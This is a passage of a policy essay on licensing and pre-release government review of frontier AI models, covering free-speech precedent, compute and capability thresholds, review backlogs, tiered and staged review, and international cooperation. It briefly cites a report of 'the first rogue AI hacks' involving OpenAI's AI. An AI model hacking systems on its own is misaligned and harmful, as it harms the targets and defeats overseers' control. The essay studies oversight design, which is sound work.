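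The main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code was protected expression, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding. Even if other courts adopted its reasoning, model weights would be harder to defend as protected expression than source code, because people cannot read ideas in them.

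Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive even if courts treat models as speech, provided the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court set out what fairness requires in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that licensed films. The Court held that a censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor must prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. An AI law with short emergency orders that only a judge could extend would nearly meet those conditions.

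The reasons for refusing a model would matter as much as the procedure. A reviewer who refuses a model because it can break into a hospital's network is regulating what the product does, but refusing one because of its answers about a president would be censorship. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make demands about a model's answers as a condition of release. A statute that allowed refusal only for listed dangerous capabilities would make those demands easier to challenge.

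The government would also need that statute to license models at all. Mark and Scher point to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. An old export law that does not mention access to AI models is a weak basis for such a power.

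## Which models are reviewed, and how reviews keep pace

Congress would also have to decide which models a licensing statute covers. Covering too few would let dangerous models reach the public unexamined, while covering too many would take up reviewers' time with harmless models and make small developers pay for unnecessary tests. Most laws and proposals select models by the computing power used to train them, the size of the developer, or what the models can do.

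### Thresholds by computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield explained in 2024 that governments had settled on this measure because developers can estimate it before training. A rule about capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A high compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. The usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the figure used in President Biden's 2023 order and in SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025. The EU's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10²⁵.

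By the end of 2026, the higher figure, 10²⁶ operations, no longer marked the frontier. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer operations than that to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, points out that Mythos and Fable may still have used more. Even so, a 10²⁶ threshold would miss most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released that year.

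Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid progress in algorithms. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, for example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies can afford large training runs. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses more capable models and covers more ordinary ones from small companies.

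Anthropic's June framework proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected that leading models use roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times as much, and that the lower figure would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks had made a better point in October, when he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Any fixed threshold will have that effect as compute gets cheaper.

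Developers can also get around a compute threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model will appear to have used little compute unless the law counts the large model's compute too. A law that counts only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

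The same problem affects a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls that measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For example, developers might respond by using more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

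### Thresholds by company size and capability

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Officials can check a company's revenue and research spending in its accounts, then apply the rules to everything it does, including models it never releases.

Anthropic would use company size as a second filter. Its framework covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the bill Sacks criticised keeps that filter, most startups would be exempt for now.

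A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, though. A small team can train a published model further until it is good at something harmful. A company could split its revenue among subsidiaries unless the law counts their revenue together. Annual accounts also lag behind a startup whose sales double every few months.

A capability threshold tracks the actual risk most closely. Executive Order 14409 uses one, though that threshold is classified and covers only hacking. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed compute figure. The drawback of a capability threshold is that the reviewer has to test a model to find out whether it must be reviewed.

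Tests also go out of date. METR measures agents by how long the tasks they can finish would take a person. By early 2026, models were close to exhausting its tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). A test that every new model passes can no longer show which of them are more dangerous.

Some definitions avoid this by comparing models with each other. The Center for American Progress's definition, which it calls a moving benchmark, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". But a model drops out of such a definition when better ones appear, even though it can still do whatever made it dangerous. A model that hacks as well as Mythos 5 may be unremarkable in 2028, but it would still be useful to a criminal attacking a hospital that had not updated its software.

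Combining the measures would work better than relying on any one. Compute and spending could determine which developers must notify the government about a new model, since both are known early. A screening test of a day or two could then determine which models need a full review. A developer below the thresholds would have to notify the government only if its own tests found a listed danger.

Legislators also have to decide which events the law covers. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI, even though OpenAI is the kind of large developer legislators had in mind.

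### Whether review protects large developers

Established companies may welcome a review that newcomers can't afford. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied how long American companies waited for approval of high-risk medical devices. The first company with a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than the companies that followed it. Stern estimated that a delay that long added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

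The technology's novelty made little difference to the wait. Waits shortened after the FDA published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted, which suggests that pioneers waited mainly because the agency had not yet worked out what to ask for. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could not afford the delay. Earlier studies of drugs found that early entrants got faster reviews, so the result may not apply to every product.

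In AI, the largest developers usually reach a new capability first. If AI review worked like device review, these developers would wait longest, and smaller rivals would benefit from tests the reviewer had already worked out. A small company with an unusual design would be worse off, because it would face the same long wait with less money to get through it.

Published guidelines would reduce the problem for everyone. The American framework is unpublished, and small developers were largely left out of its preview, so a newcomer has to go through a review to find out what reviewers want. That gives large developers an advantage unrelated to the cost of testing.

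The cost of a review matters too. Khan's commentary on OpenAI's plan compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup meets just as it reaches the frontier. She argues that whether this entrenches the big companies depends on where the threshold is and who pays. As a hypothetical example, a $5 million review would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.025 per cent of its revenue, but would cost a company with $500 million 1 per cent. A levy in proportion to revenue would remove that difference. The delay is harder to equalise, because a large company has other models to sell while it waits. A reviewer could help by giving small developers priority.

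### Open-weight and foreign models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards by training it further. In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls this the easiest argument for officials worried about security. Reviewers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do without safeguards, and try to retrain it as an attacker would. The review has to happen before release because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

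An open model therefore needs review more than an equally capable closed one, yet the American framework reportedly exempts open models.

There are still good arguments for being lenient with open models. Independent researchers can check a published model for themselves, and no government can switch it off for its users. This second advantage became more valuable after Claude Fable 5 went offline in June. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, warns businesses that they could lose access to the most advanced American tools, on which their work may depend. Blocking another set of weights also protects nobody if equally capable ones are already public.

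A reviewer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with the new model that they could not already do with published ones. When the answer is unclear, the developer could offer the model only through its own servers for, say, three months, then publish the weights if no serious problems appeared. The disclosure and court review that the Center for American Progress proposes would cover restrictions on open-weight models too.

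An American reviewer cannot delay the release of a Chinese model. But once the weights are public, the reviewer can examine the model without anyone's permission, and more deeply than it can examine most American models. The reviewer can then warn buyers, and the government can refuse to use the model.

Foreign competition also makes domestic delays more harmful. An article in War on the Rocks argues that when Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, each unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes companies and governments towards them. Much of the harm comes from the unpredictability, because customers can plan around a review that always takes a month but not around a model that suddenly becomes unavailable. The harm also depends on how far behind the competitors are. A one-month delay uses up a sixth of a six-month lead but all of a one-month lead.

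### How many reviews happen at once

The number of reviews in progress, on average, equals the number of models that arrive each day multiplied by the days each review takes. Queueing theorists call this Little's law. If 40 models arrive in a year and each review takes 30 days, the average is

40 ÷ 365 × 30 ≈ 3.3

In 2024 Belfield expected each leading company to do only one or two frontier training runs a year. In 2026 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. That is a new flagship roughly every ten weeks, or about five a year. Five developers at that pace would produce 25 flagships a year, and smaller or specialised versions could easily bring the total to 40.

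Developers also build models they do not release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, notes that his charts include three internal Anthropic models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If the law covered models used only internally, reviewers would have to review these as well.

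Suppose the reviewer has three teams, each working on one model at a time. They can finish about 36.5 reviews a year, so the backlog grows by about 3.5 a year. After one year, a new model waits about 35 days for its review to start, and after two years about 70. Within two years, a shortage of less than a tenth of the required capacity would more than triple the time to a result, from 30 days to 100.

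A fourth team would prevent the permanent backlog, but models would still wait when several arrived together. The other remedy is to give only major changes a full review. In the table below, minor changes get a five-day check.

| Models in a year | Days of review | Average in progress | Result with three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 major | 1,200 | 3.3 | Backlog grows all the time |
| 20 major, 20 minor | 700 | 1.9 | Short waits when launches coincide |
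| 10 major, 30 minor | 450 | 1.2 | Waits are rare |

The savings are large, but they depend on telling major changes from minor ones.

### Review by tiers

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most low-risk devices, such as bandages, go on sale without a review. For a moderate-risk device, the company usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full approval based on clinical evidence.

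When each new device is judged equivalent to an earlier one, small differences can add up. DePuy, a maker of artificial joints, used this route to sell a metal-on-metal hip implant in the United States without a clinical trial. Researchers later traced the chain of equivalence claims back through dozens of earlier devices, some of which had already left the market after performing badly. The company recalled the implant in 2010 because too many were failing.

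AI models could drift in the same way. Suppose a reviewer required a full review whenever a model scored at least eight points more than its predecessor on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained three points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet another seven, so neither would have needed a full review, although together they gained ten. Comparing each model with the last one that had a full review would solve this.

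Anthropic's framework has a similar weakness. It requires a new safety document when a model is "materially more capable" than any the company has deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards. A series of small improvements might never meet the first condition. The second is worth copying, since weaker safeguards can make a model more dangerous even if it is no more capable.

### Plans for later changes

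In December 2022 Congress let medical device makers get advance approval for changes they expect to make. Two years later the FDA completed its guidance on plans for such changes to AI devices. In its plan, a company describes the changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For instance, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might retrain it on images from more hospitals, provided its accuracy stayed above an agreed level.

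A developer of a frontier model could agree on a similar plan covering new filters, cheaper versions and small rounds of retraining. A medical device has an intended use that limits what the plan can allow, but a general-purpose model does not, so its plan would need limits on capability instead. If an updated model scored above an agreed limit on hacking or biology tests, or let through dangerous requests more often than before, the developer would have to stop and ask for a review.

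Because the developer would run most of these tests itself, the reviewer would have to repeat a random selection of them and keep a few test items secret. The plan should also expire when the next major model arrives, because nobody can predict which changes will matter for a model that does not exist yet.

### Review in stages

Drug regulators sometimes start a review before the application is complete. In October 2020 the European Medicines Agency began a rolling review of the Covid-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer, examining results as they arrived. It recommended approval on 21 December, three weeks after the companies had formally applied.

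Staged review shortens the wait for release but doesn't reduce the total work. If 15 of a review's 30 days happen during training, the finished model waits only 15 days, but the reviewer needs just as many staff. The emergency made this worthwhile for vaccines, and the pace of releases may make it worthwhile for AI. The reviewer could check the developer's security, prepare tests and try them on early versions of the model, leaving less for the final month.

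The reviewer would need early notice of training runs, as Belfield proposed, and access to versions that the developer might never release. Some of the early work would be wasted, because developers abandon models or change them late. The final review should repeat any early test that found no danger.

### Reliance between countries

In 2019 the FDA set up Project Orbis with the Australian and Canadian drug regulators, and others joined later. It lets companies apply for approval of a cancer drug in several countries at about the same time. The regulators share and discuss their analyses, but each makes its own decision. In the first year, 16 projects led to 60 applications across the participating countries.

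Relying on another regulator's review saves work but can spread that regulator's mistakes. Many aviation authorities accepted much of the FAA's work on the 737 MAX, and so let it fly with software that the FAA did not understand. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did.

Project Orbis works because its members ask for similar evidence and have agreements that let them exchange confidential information. In AI, the American and British institutes came close to this in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. A wider network of national institutes held its first joint test that November. The test used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, so the institutes did not have to negotiate for access.

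Many governments would have to rely on someone else's tests. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. They recommend coordinating evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it.

Access is the main obstacle. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the rules on who may see frontier models as fragmented and set ad hoc by the developers. In October, Conner found that it was still an open question whether the American framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute might have to wait for the public release.

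Governments could still rely on each other's findings without sharing models. But a government would need to know which version the other's testers had, which tests they ran and how long they spent on them. Without those details, it could not tell from a score whether the testers had stopped too early.

If both countries have access, they could divide the work. One might lead on hacking and the other on biology, with each repeating a random fifth of the other's tests. Each would then do about 60 per cent of a full review. The overlap would also make capture harder, because a developer would have to influence two governments to hide a finding that both had tested for.

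### Rules that can change

All these methods require the reviewer to revise its own rules, because thresholds, tiers and tests go out of date. Khan warns that an adaptive body also exercises discretion, and that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. In AI, that party is usually a leading developer.

Bank regulation offers some support for this. From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models instead of fixed rules to calculate how much capital they needed. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Large banks adopted the models, got lower capital requirements and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks.

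But the German case shows the danger of letting companies supply the measurements more than the danger of revising rules. Fixed rules can favour companies too. If legislators leave a 10²⁶ threshold unchanged while algorithms improve, more and more of the leading developers' models will become exempt without any lobbying. A company that benefits from an outdated rule only has to block its revision, which is usually easier than getting a new rule passed. Khan's warning is therefore a reason to control how the rules change rather than to freeze them.

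Her own answer is public comment. When an American agency changes a binding rule, it normally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and give reasons. A developer can still argue for a weaker test, but others can see the argument and answer it. Tran and colleagues found that universities cited far more research than businesses did in comments on AI policy, which suggests that such answers would be well informed. But the process often takes a year or more, and in that time a company like OpenAI might release five flagship models. When a change is urgent, an agency can put the rule into effect at once and take comments afterwards. Agencies would have to keep classified test items out of the process, but they could still take comments on the method for choosing them.

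Fixed review dates keep the rules on which models are covered from being neglected. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature makes the decision, so a company that wants a change has to persuade both bodies. Anthropic's framework also calls for a review of its coverage criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. A schedule helps because legislators can start with an imperfect threshold if they know when they will correct it. AI can change a lot in a year, so a serious incident involving an uncovered model should trigger an earlier review.

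Expiry clauses put more pressure on legislators, because a rule lapses unless they renew it. Useful rules can lapse along with obsolete ones. In July 2023 the law behind a federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists expired after one senator blocked its extension, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants. Regular renewals also give companies a chance to negotiate, as they do with the FDA's user fees.

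Expiry clauses would suit change plans, lighter tiers and any exemption for open-weight models, because developers would have to produce evidence that these are still safe to get them renewed. The duty to submit models for review should continue until Congress repeals it, because if it expired, developers would gain by delaying its renewal.
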